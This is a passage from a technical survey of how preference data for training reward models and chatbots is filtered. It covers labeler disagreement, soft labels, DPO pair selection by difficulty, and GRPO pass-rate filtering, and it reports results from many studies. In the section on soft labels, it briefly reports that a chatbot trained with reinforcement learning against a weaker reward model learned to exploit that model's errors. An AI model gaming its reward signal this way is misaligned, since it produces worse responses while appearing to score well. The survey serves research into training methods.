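| Task | Underspecified prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Response style | Length | 38% | 44% |
| | Format | 20% | 32% |
| | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
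| | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| | Capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| | One response complies, one refuses | 5% | 4% |
| | Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Mistakes, hallucinations, broken output | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that factors such as length, complexity and underspecified prompts influence more than 75% of disagreements, and that most disagreements come from individual taste. The evidence is suggestive but limited. The researchers identified the causes by interpreting the pairs themselves, and three of them agreed only moderately (κ of 0.59 and 0.58) when they independently coded 50 new pairs from each dataset. Also, a difference in length could lead people to disagree about two responses, but its presence doesn't show that it did.

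If the taxonomy is roughly right, an agreement threshold removes pairs about length, format and refusals more often than other pairs. The reward model then learns about these subjects mostly from cases where all labelers agree.

The outcome also depends on whom the developer hires. In MultiPref, two crowdworkers and two experts labeled each pair. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, found that the two experts disagreed on 50.1% of pairs. On the 2,885 pairs where both groups were internally unanimous, the experts' label differed from the crowdworkers' on 23.6%, including 9.2% where the two groups chose opposite winners. An agreement threshold applied within either group would have kept all of these pairs. Across the whole dataset, the groups disagreed about as often when the responses came from models of similar quality as when one model was much better, so dropping pairs from similar models would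 not have removed the disagreement.

### What a reward model predicts on divided pairs

Zhang and colleagues tested whether Bradley–Terry reward models give similar scores to two responses when people disagree about which is better. They trained reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open-weight language model, either on the majority label for each pair or on every vote as a separate example. The table shows the average probability that the models gave to the response they scored higher. In "strongly divided" pairs, each response had at least one labeler who significantly preferred it.

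| Test pairs | MultiPref, majority labels | MultiPref, all votes | HelpSteer2, majority labels | HelpSteer2, all votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed preference | 0.786 | 0.669 | 0.751 | 0.718 |
| Agreed tie | 0.663 | 0.580 | 0.673 | 0.631 |
| Divided | 0.798 | 0.663 | 0.722 | 0.678 |
| Strongly divided | 0.820 | 0.690 | 0.731 | 0.694 |

On MultiPref, the model trained on majority labels was slightly more confident about strongly divided pairs than about pairs on which people agreed. With only 74 strongly divided pairs, the increase may be due to chance, but a model that could detect disagreement should have been much less confident about them. Training on all the votes lowered confidence by a similar amount on every kind of pair, so the model still did not distinguish divided pairs from agreed ones. A plausible explanation is that the two responses in a strongly divided pair also differ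 in obvious ways, such as length, and a model that has learned even a modest preference for length will apply it to them.

Language models that judge responses have the same problem. With a standard judging prompt, one picked a winner on 73.8% of the MultiPref pairs that labelers disagreed on and 73.1% of the pairs they agreed on. When labelers disagreed about whether complying with a request was better than refusing it, the judge chose the compliant response 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. On underspecified prompts, responses that covered several interpretations averaged 8.48 out of 10, and responses that asked what the user meant averaged 6.94. A developer who replaces divided human votes with such a judge therefore gets a definite answer that reflects the judge's biases.

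### Three explanations for one split

One MultiPref prompt asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. Labelers disagreed about which of two responses was better. The first lists factors to consider in 356 words, and the second says in 53 words that it depends on the person's taste.

Labelers who disagreed may have been guessing because the two responses seemed equally good to them. If so, the responses should get the same score, and dropping the pair loses only the modest evidence that the 300 extra words in one of them made no difference.

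Alternatively, five labelers may always want a thorough answer and the other five a short one. Each group might choose its favorite 95% of the time, which corresponds to score differences of 3 in opposite directions. Those differences average to zero, but a chatbot that treats every user as the average person will disappoint half of them. It can satisfy nearly all of them if it learns which kind of answer each user prefers. Dropping the pair removes the evidence that there are two groups.

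The labelers may also have disagreed because the prompt didn't say who the necklace was for. Some may have imagined a close friend and preferred the short answer, while others imagined a colleague they barely knew and wanted the list. The best response might be to ask who the necklace is for, but neither response does this, so votes on this pair can't favor it. The split is still useful as a sign that someone should write a third response.

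A filter that drops evenly divided pairs treats them alike whether the labelers were guessing, belonged to two groups with different preferences, or lacked context. If a long and a short answer are tied, one more vote for the long answer is enough for a majority label to record a clear preference for it. If people were guessing, the errors go in both directions and tend to cancel over many pairs. If there are two groups, the errors do not cancel. When 60% of people want long answers, the majority of three random labelers favors the long answer 65% of the time, and the majority of 101 does so 98% of the time. Hiring more labelers therefore makes the label a worse description of what people want. If context was missing, the majority label rewards a response for guessing it correctly, even though the user might have meant something else.

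More data can help show why labelers disagreed. Those who were guessing will often change their answers when asked again. If they belong to two groups with different preferences about length, they will mostly repeat their answers and vote with the same people on other pairs where length is at issue. If they disagreed because the prompt didn't say who the recipient was, adding that should reduce the disagreement.

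### Training on all the votes

The simplest alternative to a majority label is a soft label, the share of labelers who chose each answer. After a 7–3 vote, the model is trained to give the majority answer a probability of 70%. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues that where the uncertainty is genuine, this distribution is the ground truth, and that the usual practice discards it even though classifiers already output probabilities.

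Soft labels can help substantially with the most disputed cases. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) trained models to find arguments with unstated parts. Labelers disagreed most about the implicit ones. Soft labels raised recall on these from 0.608 to 0.706, because majority voting had tended to mark them as containing no such argument. The models being compared also had different training objectives, so the soft labels may not account for the whole gain.

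The results for reward models are less consistent. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) trained Bradley–Terry models on soft and majority labels and tested them on the RewardBench and PPE-P benchmarks. The results below are for a 3-billion-parameter model. The Brier score is the average squared error of the predicted probabilities, so lower is better.

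| Training data | Labels | RewardBench accuracy | RewardBench Brier | PPE-P accuracy | PPE-P Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | Soft | 71.7% | 0.209 | 59.3% | 0.236 |
| | Majority | 75.9% | 0.194 | 57.1% | 0.295 |
| HelpSteer3 | Soft | 79.4% | 0.169 | 60.9% | 0.267 |
| | Majority | 77.7% | 0.178 | 60.3% | 0.285 |

Soft labels did better in three of the four comparisons, but majority labels were clearly better for models trained on MultiPref and tested on RewardBench. Fang and colleagues also used the MultiPref models to train a chatbot by reinforcement learning. The reward model trained on majority labels soon led to worse responses, as judged by a stronger reward model, because the chatbot learned to exploit the weaker model's errors. The two kinds of label performed about equally well when the reward model was used only to pick the best of several finished responses.

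Soft labels still do not distinguish guessing from a conflict between two groups, since both give the two responses equal scores. Zhang and colleagues therefore had their reward model predict a mean and a variance for each response. A labeler's vote then depends on a random difference in reward between the two responses. A difference of less than 0.5 in either direction is a tie, 0.5 to 1.5 is a slight preference, and anything larger is a significant one. If the difference averages zero with a standard deviation of 0.3, the model predicts that 90% of people will call the pair a tie. If the standard deviation is 3, it predicts that 13% will call it a tie and 31% will significantly prefer each response.

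AUROC measures how well each model identified diverging pairs. It is the chance that the model ranks a random diverging pair as more divisive than a random agreed one, so guessing gives 0.5. On MultiPref, the Bradley–Terry model trained on majority labels scored 0.458 and the mean-and-variance model scored 0.615, though they predicted individual votes about equally well (0.663 and 0.664 accuracy). On HelpSteer2, a model that predicted the full distribution of helpfulness ratings scored 0.648. The last two models detect some disagreement but would miss much of it.

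Recording how strongly people prefer a response is important for this method. Fang and colleagues prove that if labelers only say which response is better, multiplying all the means and standard deviations by the same number leaves the predictions unchanged, so the data cannot determine the size of the variance. They solve this by also labeling whether each response exceeds a low and a high standard of quality. With these labels, the RewardBench accuracy of models trained on MultiPref rose to between 78.4% and 82.1%. However, existing reward models and language models supplied the quality labels, so some of the gain may come from what those models had already learned.

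Another approach is to model the labelers. MultiPref has 227 labelers with an average of about 184 votes each, which is not much data for training a separate reward model per person. *RE-PO* (2025) instead estimates a single reliability score for each labeler and gives less weight to votes that are probably wrong. The baseline was direct preference optimization, which trains a chatbot on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Adding the reliability estimates raised the chatbot's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 36.7% to 41.1% with Llama-3-8B and from 28.8% to 31.8% with Mistral-7B.

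As with the item response models, a careful labeler with unusual tastes can look unreliable. The benchmark may not reveal this mistake because its judge is a language model, whose verdicts can depend on which labelers it tends to agree with. Jha found that three other language models agreed more with MultiPref's crowdworkers than with its experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points.

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) trains a group of reward models and tries to make the share of models that prefer a response equal the share of labelers who do. This does not require knowing who cast each vote. When labelers split 5–5, the result can be two sets of reward models with opposite preferences, which a developer could use to build chatbots for different users.

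### The case for filtering

Individual votes are noisy even when tastes are stable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and chose the same response in 68.0% of them. They made the same choice 73.9% of the time when they had first called a response much better, and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better. The sample is too small to be sure of that difference, but the team decided to test its models only on the stronger preferences. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found 44 cases in another dataset where one person had scored the same response to the same prompt twice and the scores differed by 15 to 90 points. The paper searched specifically for inconsistent ratings, so this count does not show how common they are.

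We would expect a consistency of 68% if people chose their usual favorite 80% of the time, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Three labelers with identical tastes and this reliability would split 2–1 on 48% of pairs, so a 2–1 vote is weak evidence of different values. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), which criticizes majority voting on hate speech labels, acknowledges that a lone dissenter may have misread the post. For this reason, *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) also filtered its data, keeping only items with at least four labelers, which left 2,467 samples from HelpSteer2.

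Training mainly on pairs that labelers disagree on also works badly. Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained reward models on four sets of 2,000 comparisons between summaries. The set with the lowest agreement gave the least accurate model. A set with a range of agreement levels gave the most accurate one, ahead of the set with the highest agreement. The summarizer trained with the mixed set's reward model also wrote the best summaries.

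The training set also affected what the reward models learned. Scores from the mixed-set model had a rank correlation of 0.54 with expert ratings of coherence, compared with 0.35 for the high-agreement model. For factual consistency with the source text, the high-agreement model did better, with a correlation of 0.75 compared with 0.35 for the mixed-set model. A developer who cares mainly about factual accuracy might therefore be right to favor high-agreement data. In the underlying dataset, agreement between researchers ranged from about 65% on the hardest comparisons to 80% on the easiest, but rose to about 95% after they discussed them. Discussion can therefore recover pairs that a threshold would drop, although some people may agree without changing their minds.

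Nvidia's results also support its strict rules, though not conclusively. A reward model trained on HelpSteer2 scored 88.8% on RewardBench, while the same base model trained on the original HelpSteer, which had one labeler per response, scored 66.1%. HelpSteer2 also had stronger responses, different prompts and better quality control, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of dropping disagreements. More elaborate alternatives can also fail. An earlier kind of mean-and-variance model predicted MultiPref's votes with an accuracy of only 0.533. Zhang and colleagues themselves recommend removing divisive prompts from benchmarks that use a language model as judge, because picking a single winner on them penalizes reasonable responses.

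Measuring disagreement is also expensive because each sample needs several labelers. HelpSteer2 used an average of 3.41 per sample, while many datasets have only one per sample. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* could use only a small part of one of its datasets because most comparisons had a single label. *ResponseRank* (2025) trained on one randomly chosen vote of MultiPref's four for each comparison, to imitate ordinary data collection.

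A developer who has only one vote per pair can still avoid some of the distortion that majority labels introduce. *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) shows that training on one randomly drawn vote per example has the same expected objective as training on the soft label. In its experiments on small photographs with only a few votes each, using the individual votes in turn worked better than averaging them. With a budget of 4,000 votes, a developer could therefore collect one vote on each of 4,000 pairs instead of four on each of 1,000. If the labelers are a random sample of the intended users, the votes still reflect how preferences divide on average. However, the developer cannot tell which pairs divided people, or why.

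## Choosing preference pairs by difficulty

When a dataset has only one label per pair, a developer cannot filter by disagreement but can still use a model to estimate how hard each pair is. Researchers disagree about whether to keep the easiest pairs or the hardest. Most of their experiments use direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model.

### How DPO learns from a pair

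DPO compares the chatbot with a frozen copy of itself from before this training, the reference model. The implicit reward of a response y to a prompt x is

r̂(x, y) = β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)),

where π(y | x) is the chatbot's current probability of producing the response, π_ref(y | x) is the reference model's, and β is a constant that the developer sets (not the rationality coefficient). The implicit reward is positive if training has made the response more likely. Let Δ be the implicit reward of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one. The loss for the pair is then

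−log σ(Δ),

which is the reward-model loss with implicit rewards in place of scores.

The formula comes from reinforcement learning with a reward model, in which the chatbot is rewarded for its responses but penalized for moving away from the reference model. *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) explains that the best chatbot under this rule satisfies r̂(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x), where r is the true reward and c depends only on the prompt. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so c cancels when one r̂ is subtracted from the other, and DPO can fit the preferences directly.

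Before training, Δ is 0 and the loss is 0.69 for every pair. With β = 0.1, raising Δ to 1 requires making the preferred response e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times more likely relative to the rejected one. In a 300-word response, changing each word's probability by about 3% is enough.

In DPO, a pair's influence on the chatbot is proportional to σ(−Δ), which is 0.05 at Δ = 3, 0.5 at Δ = 0 and 0.95 at Δ = −3. Other things being equal, the chatbot therefore learns most from pairs in which it favors the rejected response, whether or not the label is right.

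### Keeping the pairs with the lowest loss

*Principled Data Selection for Alignment* introduced Selective DPO, which drops the pairs with the highest validation loss. The researchers split the dataset in half at random, trained a model with DPO on each half, and used each model to compute the loss on the half it had not seen. They did this for three random splits, training six models in total, and averaged the three losses for each pair. Like any filter based on loss, this is a choice filter. "Hard" here means that models trained on similar data could not predict the label or predicted the opposite one.

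In the main experiment, the researchers kept the easiest half of UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 61,000 pairs of responses that a language model had rated. They tested the chatbots on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model compares their responses to 805 prompts with those of GPT-4 Turbo, and on Arena-Hard, a similar test with harder prompts.

| Model | Training pairs | AlpacaEval 2 win rate | AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected | Arena-Hard win rate |
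|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | All | 12.5% | 15.1% | 10.4% |
| | Easiest half | 28.9% | 27.1% | 17.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | All | 15.5% | 18.2% | 15.9% |
| | Easiest half | 25.3% | 24.9% | 24.1% |

The paper describes the gain on AlpacaEval 2 as 9 to 16%, meaning percentage points. The figures for ordinary DPO come from an earlier paper, so differences in tuning may explain part of the gain. But in the researchers' own runs, which used the same settings with and without the hard pairs, including those pairs lowered win rates by 9.4 points overall across four models. The order of the easy pairs made little difference, so the benefit came from leaving out the hard ones.

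The researchers argue that hard pairs exceed the model's capacity and are not necessarily mislabeled. Flipping the labels on the hardest 40% of pairs did not help, but this is weak evidence, because flipping them all can help only if most of them are wrong. If 30% were wrong, flipping them all would leave 70% wrong. A better test used a reward model to choose which individual labels to flip, and win rates rose only from 12.5% to 13.1% for Mistral-7B and from 15.5% to 15.9% for Llama-3-8B.

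Examples in the paper's appendix suggest that the high-loss pairs include both correctly labeled hard tasks and labeling errors. Near the 60th percentile of difficulty, where performance starts to decline, the labels are correct but the tasks are demanding, such as adding an 8-digit number to a 15-digit one or translating Japanese into Filipino. Two of the three hardest pairs are mislabeled, according to the paper. In one, the user asked for punctuation, and the labeler preferred a response that added an unrequested description of the Alaskan coast.

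Dropping the harder half of the preference pairs removes correct judgments about difficult tasks along with mistaken ones. The effect is visible on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems.

| Model | Before DPO | DPO on all pairs | DPO on the easiest half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 40.7% | 30.4% | 14.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 81.4% | 82.8% | 80.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 50.6% | 54.8% | 48.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 41.9% | 44.4% | 43.7% |

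All four models scored lower after training on the easiest half of the pairs than after training on all of them, though Gemma's difference was less than a point. The researchers attribute Mistral-7B's large drop partly to the missing math examples and partly to formatting, since the model often gave the right answer in a conversational style that the automatic grader did not accept. Keeping the easiest 60% of pairs instead of 50% raised Mistral-7B's score to 28.6%.

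The best share of pairs to keep also depended on model size. On a smaller dataset of 7,000 pairs, it was about 64% for a 3-billion-parameter model, 71% for a 7-billion one and 81% for a 14-billion one. These figures are approximate because they are the peaks of curves fitted to ten runs per model, but the trend supports the explanation based on capacity. A developer who chose a cutoff for a small model and reused it for a larger one would discard pairs that the larger model could learn from.

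### Keeping the pairs with the smallest gap

Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, recommend nearly the reverse. They used a chatbot that had already been through preference training to compute Δ for every pair, kept the 10% of pairs with the smallest values, and trained other models on them.

They argue that a pair with Δ near zero is informative because the model is uncertain about it, and that it influences training more than a pair with a large positive Δ. But they rank pairs by the signed value of Δ, so a pair at −5 comes before one at 0. The method therefore first selects pairs in which the scoring model clearly favors the rejected response. If at least 10% of pairs are like this, the selected set contains only such pairs. A share that high is plausible, since the reward models that Qi and colleagues trained on full datasets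 disagreed with 22% to 30% of the labels in RewardBench, a test of reward models.

The score Qi and colleagues use therefore depends on the recorded choice, as validation loss does. Since −log σ(Δ) falls as Δ rises, ranking pairs from smallest to largest gap also ranks them from highest to lowest loss. If both methods used the same scoring model, the first pairs that Qi and colleagues keep would be the first that Selective DPO drops.

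They trained a 2-billion-parameter reward model and tested its accuracy on RewardBench. They also trained an 8-billion-parameter chatbot with DPO and measured its length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.

| Dataset | Reward model: smallest-gap 10% | Random 10% | All pairs | Chatbot: smallest-gap 10% | Random 10% | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 70.6% | 68.8% | 70.1% | 17.9% | 16.6% | 17.8% |
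| Skywork | 75.9% | 71.9% | 78.1% | 20.6% | 19.6% | 18.1% |
| UltraFeedback | 73.3% | 70.2% | 73.9% | 18.4% | 17.5% | 18.4% |
| RLHFlow | 75.2% | 73.9% | 75.6% | 19.9% | 18.6% | 18.7% |

The smallest-gap pairs beat random selection every time. They also beat three other ways of choosing 10% of the data, except on RLHFlow, where a method based on how poorly the text compresses gave a better reward model. Compared with training on all the data, they produced a more accurate reward model only on SHP, but chatbots trained on them did as well or better on all four datasets.

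The effect of choosing hard pairs varied by type of question. On RewardBench's Chat-Hard section, which contains subtle and deliberately tricky comparisons, the reward model trained on the 10% of Skywork's pairs with the smallest gaps was 77.9% accurate, compared with 64.3% for a random 10% and 68.9% for the full dataset. On reasoning questions, it was only 61.4% accurate, compared with 63.4% for the random pairs and 83.5% for the full dataset. For reasoning, 10% of the data was too little, whether the pairs were hard or random.

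On SHP, keeping more than 10% of the pairs made little difference. Accuracy was 62.8% with the 5% of pairs that had the smallest gaps, 70.6% with 10%, 71.1% with 15%, and between 69.8% and 70.8% with 20% or more.

### Two pairs with the same loss

An invented example shows why both methods can work and what each risks. A user writes that a shirt costs $40 after a 20% discount and asks for the original price, which is $50.

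In one pair, the first response gives $50 with a short calculation and the second explains how to wash shirts. The labeler clicks the wrong button and records a preference for the washing advice. The scoring model's score for the $50 answer is higher by 2, so Δ = −2 and the loss is 2.13.

In another pair, the first response again gives $50. The second adds 20% to $40 in several confidently worded steps and gets $48. A careful labeler correctly prefers $50, but the scoring model is misled by the longer response and scores it 2 higher, so Δ is again −2 and the loss is 2.13.

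| Pair | Δ | Loss | Keep low loss | Keep smallest Δ | Keep largest absolute gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, right label | 2 | 0.13 | Kept | Dropped | Kept |
| Near-tie | 0 | 0.69 | Borderline | Borderline | Dropped |
| Easy, wrong label | −2 | 2.13 | Dropped | Kept | Kept |
| Subtle, right label | −2 | 2.13 | Dropped | Kept | Kept |

No threshold on this loss can separate the slip from the careful judgment. Whether it works better to drop or keep high-loss pairs depends on whether most of them are slips or careful judgments. Telling them apart requires something else, such as a better model that gets the discount right.

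Huang and colleagues ran into this problem when selecting pairs that a reward model could tell apart but the chatbot could not yet. Their first score subtracted the chatbot's signed gap from the reward model's. In one pair, the reward model favored the wrong answer by 6.2, while the chatbot favored the right one by 5.5. The score was 6.2 − (−5.5) = 11.7, nearly seven times the average, so the method would have prioritized a wrong label.

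They therefore used absolute gaps:

score = |reward model's gap| − |chatbot's gap|.

The pair now scores 6.2 − 5.5 = 0.7, below the average of about 1.3. GPT-4 agreed with the labels much more often for pairs selected this way than for pairs selected by the first score. Training on the top 40% also produced better chatbots than training on pairs selected by either gap alone. However, the new score would also be 0.7 if the reward model had been right and the chatbot wrong. Selecting by this score therefore leaves out pairs that could correct a confident mistake, including the subtle pair about the shirt.

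### When another model measures the gap

Several studies define a hard pair as one whose responses get similar scores from a separate reward model. Selecting pairs by the absolute gap between these scores is a situation filter.

In *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) applied such a filter to a dataset of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. They trained a reward model on all the pairs, used it to compute the absolute gaps, and trained a second reward model on the pairs with the largest gaps. They then used the second model to train a chatbot by reinforcement learning. GPT-4 judged how often the chatbot's responses beat the preferred responses in the test data.

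| Model | All pairs | Best random share | Best large-gap share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 64.8% | 61.5% | 69.9% (40% kept) |
| Llama-2-7B | 80.1% | 80.5% | 89.8% (60% kept) |
| Mistral-7B | 64.3% | 68.8% | 75.0% (50% kept) |

These are the best results from several filtering levels, so they overstate how well both the filter and random selection perform. Performance generally fell when the filter removed more than about half of the data, which Lin and colleagues attribute to the reward model learning a simplified preference. They also mention that keeping the pairs with the smallest gaps instead produced reward models that were less than 50% accurate.

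They argue that filtering helps because a single vote misrepresents a close comparison. If 55% of labelers would prefer one response, one vote still records a complete win for either response, whereas if 95% would prefer it, one vote is nearly right. GPT-4's repeated judgments supported this explanation. They were more consistent for pairs with large gaps, and they agreed with the original labels on 83% of pairs in the fifth with the largest gaps. Filtering made the reward models more confident but not noticeably more accurate on the test data.

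*Less is More* (2025) also favors large gaps, combining those from reward models with implicit ones to reduce the influence of noisy pairs.

An error in the scoring model can make an easy pair look hard. Wibisono, Ismail and colleagues, in *Are Easier or Harder Examples Better?*, avoided this problem by assuming access to an oracle, a reward model whose scores they treated as correct. They used the gap between the oracle's scores for the two responses to select pairs for training reward models, for DPO, and for group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. Training on the easier pairs gave better performance in all three, especially with smaller base models. The easiest 20% often matched or beat the full dataset with a fifth of the training compute.

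The advantage remained when Wibisono and colleagues made the reward estimates noisy. If the oracle also determines which response counts as preferred, the gap is never negative and the score describes only the situation. This is the strongest evidence that pairs with small gaps can be less useful even when they are labeled correctly. One possible reason is that a binary label doesn't record how much better the preferred response is. The DPO loss keeps pushing two responses apart even if one is only slightly better, so it exaggerates small differences.

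Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, found that the training method is part of the problem. They divided UltraFeedback into three difficulty levels by the gap between a language model's ratings of the two responses, and trained on 5,000 pairs from each. With DPO, performance fell from the easy level to the hard one.

They suspect that nearly identical responses cause likelihood displacement, in which DPO makes both responses less likely. When two responses share most of their wording, it is hard to lower the probability of one without lowering the other's. The loss can still fall when both drop, because it depends only on the difference. If β = 0.1 and the log-probability of the preferred response falls by 5 while that of the rejected one falls by 15, Δ rises to 1 and the loss improves, although the preferred response is now less than 1% as likely as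 before.

Pang and colleagues used DPO only for pairs with a rating gap of at least 0.5. For the other 7,387 pairs, about 12% of the data, they used supervised fine-tuning, which trains the chatbot to reproduce the preferred response and ignores the rejected one. This worked better than ordinary DPO on three tests in which a language model judged the responses. The chatbot still learns from the preferred responses in these harder pairs, but it no longer learns why they were slightly better than the rejected ones.

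### Dropping hard prompts

A developer can also judge difficulty before there is any pair to compare. In *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization*, Xiao, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied chatbots that learn from their own responses. For each prompt, the chatbot writes several responses, and a reward model chooses the best as the preferred response and the worst as the rejected one. They measured a prompt's difficulty by the mean reward of ten sampled responses, and counted a prompt as hard if the mean was low. This score depends on the prompt, the chatbot and the reward model, but not on any recorded choice. It also doesn't measure the gap between responses, so a prompt with ten equally excellent responses counts as easy even though choosing between them is hard.

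Bradley–Terry training fits only the reward differences between responses to the same prompt, so in theory mean rewards for different prompts may not be comparable. But when Xiao and colleagues sorted prompts into four difficulty levels, GPT-4o's ratings agreed with the level in more than 85% of cases.

Some chatbots were trained on the hardest quarter of UltraFeedback's prompts, and others on an equal number of the remaining prompts. The table gives their length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

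| Starting model | Before training | Hardest quarter | Same number of easier prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-3-8B-SFT | 18.1% | 24.2% | 29.5% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 17.6% | 26.0% | 28.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.8% | 34.3% | 34.8% |

Training on hard prompts still improved all three chatbots, but less than training on easier ones did, and for the strongest chatbot the difference was almost zero. For the other two, dropping the hardest quarter of the full dataset slightly improved the results. Keeping only the easiest 30% raised Tulu's length-corrected win rate from 34.4% to 38.9% and Mistral's from 29.2% to 31.4%. The gains on Arena-Hard were smaller, at 1.3 and 1.9 points.

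Xiao and colleagues then tried to make the hard prompts useful by choosing the preferred response from 20 samples instead of 5, or by taking it from a much larger model. Neither change raised Tulu's length-corrected win rate by more than 0.1 points. They conclude that the limit is the chatbot's capacity, not the quality of the preferred responses. Alternatively, the reward model may judge responses to hard prompts poorly, in which case sampling more responses would give it more chances to pick a bad one.

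### What could explain the opposite results

The studies do not measure the same thing, as the table shows.

| Study | What "hard" means | Does the score depend on the recorded choice? | Recommended selection | What the test measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* | High validation loss | Yes | Easiest 50% of UltraFeedback | Judged chat responses |
| Qi and colleagues | Small signed implicit gap | Yes | Hardest 10% | Reward-model accuracy and judged chat responses |
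| Lin and colleagues | Small absolute reward gap | No | Easiest 40–60% | Judged helpfulness and harmlessness |
| Wibisono and colleagues | Small oracle gap | Not if the oracle sets the labels | Easiest 20% | Performance after three kinds of training |
| Pang and colleagues | Small rating gap | No | All, with fine-tuning on the hardest | Judged chat responses |
| Xiao and colleagues | Low mean reward | No | Easiest 30% of prompts | Judged chat responses |

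The definitions are not interchangeable. In the Selective DPO experiments, reward gaps overlapped heavily between pairs with low and high validation loss, so filtering by reward gap and filtering by validation loss would often keep different pairs. But different definitions cannot explain why Selective DPO disagrees with Qi and colleagues, because both rank pairs by the signed implicit gap.

Model size does not fully explain the disagreement either. Larger models benefited from more of the hard pairs in the Selective DPO experiments, and Wibisono and colleagues found that the advantage of easy pairs was greatest in small models. But Qi and colleagues, whose study favors hard pairs, did not use the largest models. They trained a 2-billion-parameter reward model and the same 8-billion-parameter Tulu chatbot that did better on easy prompts in Xiao and colleagues' experiments. Size may still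 matter for current models, which are much larger than any in the Selective DPO experiments.

The number of pairs kept could partly explain the disagreement over easy and hard pairs, but not in the way pruning theory suggests. In that theory, easy examples are better when data are scarce, yet Qi and colleagues favor hard pairs when keeping 10% of the data, and Wibisono and colleagues favor easy ones when keeping 20%. Percentages can also mislead, because 10% of SHP is about 38,500 pairs, more than half the size of UltraFeedback. A very small set of easy pairs may be too uniform. Lin and colleagues and Selective DPO both report worse results when too few pairs are kept.

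Qi and colleagues did not train on the 10% of pairs with the largest gaps, which would have been the direct test. They included a 10% version of Selective DPO, which performed worse than their method. But they describe it as choosing pairs by policy margin and reward-model uncertainty, whereas the original used validation loss and kept half of the data. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about Selective DPO as originally designed.

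The choice of test accounts for some of the disagreement. Selecting hard pairs helped most on RewardBench's tricky comparisons, and selecting easy ones lowered scores on math problems. A developer who looked only at average chat responses would miss both effects. However, easy pairs and prompts also did better on Arena-Hard, whose prompts are meant to be difficult. Hard prompts alone may not reveal a loss if the judge is a language model that rewards good style. GSM8K, by contrast, has answers that a program can check, and RewardBench has known labels.

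The reliability of the labels and of the scoring model could also matter. *ξ-DPO* (2026) uses a loss that downweights pairs once their gap exceeds a cutoff, and the best cutoff differed between datasets. Downweighting the easiest 5% worked best where gaps were small and the rankings reliable, while downweighting only the easiest 0.1% worked better where gaps were large and more of the difficult pairs had weak or wrong rankings. Using the 0.1% cutoff on data with small gaps and reliable rankings made the chatbot repeat itself. This fits the shirt example, in which the value of a high-loss pair depends on whether its label is right.

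But label quality cannot be the whole explanation, because two of the studies got conflicting results on the same kind of human preference data. Lin and colleagues trained reward models on the pairs with the smallest gaps in Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, and the models did worse than chance. Qi and colleagues trained on the smallest-gap 10% of that data and reached 70.5% on RewardBench, compared with 68.0% for a random 10% and 71.1% for all of it. The two studies defined the gap differently and used different scoring models and tests, and neither varied these one at a time.

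None of these studies asked people to check the labels on the high-loss pairs and then trained separate models on the correctly and incorrectly labeled ones. So it is unclear how much of the harm from hard pairs comes from wrong labels and how much comes from correct labels that the model could not use.

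## Dropping problems by pass rate in reinforcement learning

When developers train a language model on math or programming problems, a program can usually check the final answer, so wrong labels matter less than in preference data. But the model has to produce the answers itself, and it may produce very few right ones on a hard problem. Many developers therefore filter problems by pass rate (the share of sampled answers graded correct). Dropping the hard problems also discards the rare right answers that could have taught the model how to solve them.

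### How GRPO learns from a group of answers

The usual training method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each problem, the model samples a group of G answers, and the grader gives each one a reward r of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The training program then computes an advantage for each answer:

advantage = (r − mean reward in the group) / standard deviation of rewards in the group.

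Training raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of the others. Some versions subtract the mean but skip the division.

If one of eight answers is right, the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so the right answer gets an advantage of 2.65 and each wrong one gets −0.38. If four are right, each right answer gets 1 and each wrong one gets −1. A single right answer therefore has a large influence, which is useful if the model found a sound method but harmful if it guessed.

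If all eight answers are wrong, or all eight are right, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the problem has no effect on the model. DAPO, a popular variant of GRPO, trains only on groups with at least one right answer and at least one wrong one (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2025, *Explore Data Left Behind in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*).

For a problem with pass rate p, the chance that a group of G answers includes both right and wrong ones is 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G.

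| Pass rate | Mixed group, 8 samples | Mixed group, 32 samples |
|---|---|---|
| 1% or 99% | 7.7% | 27.5% |
| 5% or 95% | 33.7% | 80.6% |
| 10% or 90% | 57.0% | 96.6% |
| 50% | 99.2% | almost 100% |

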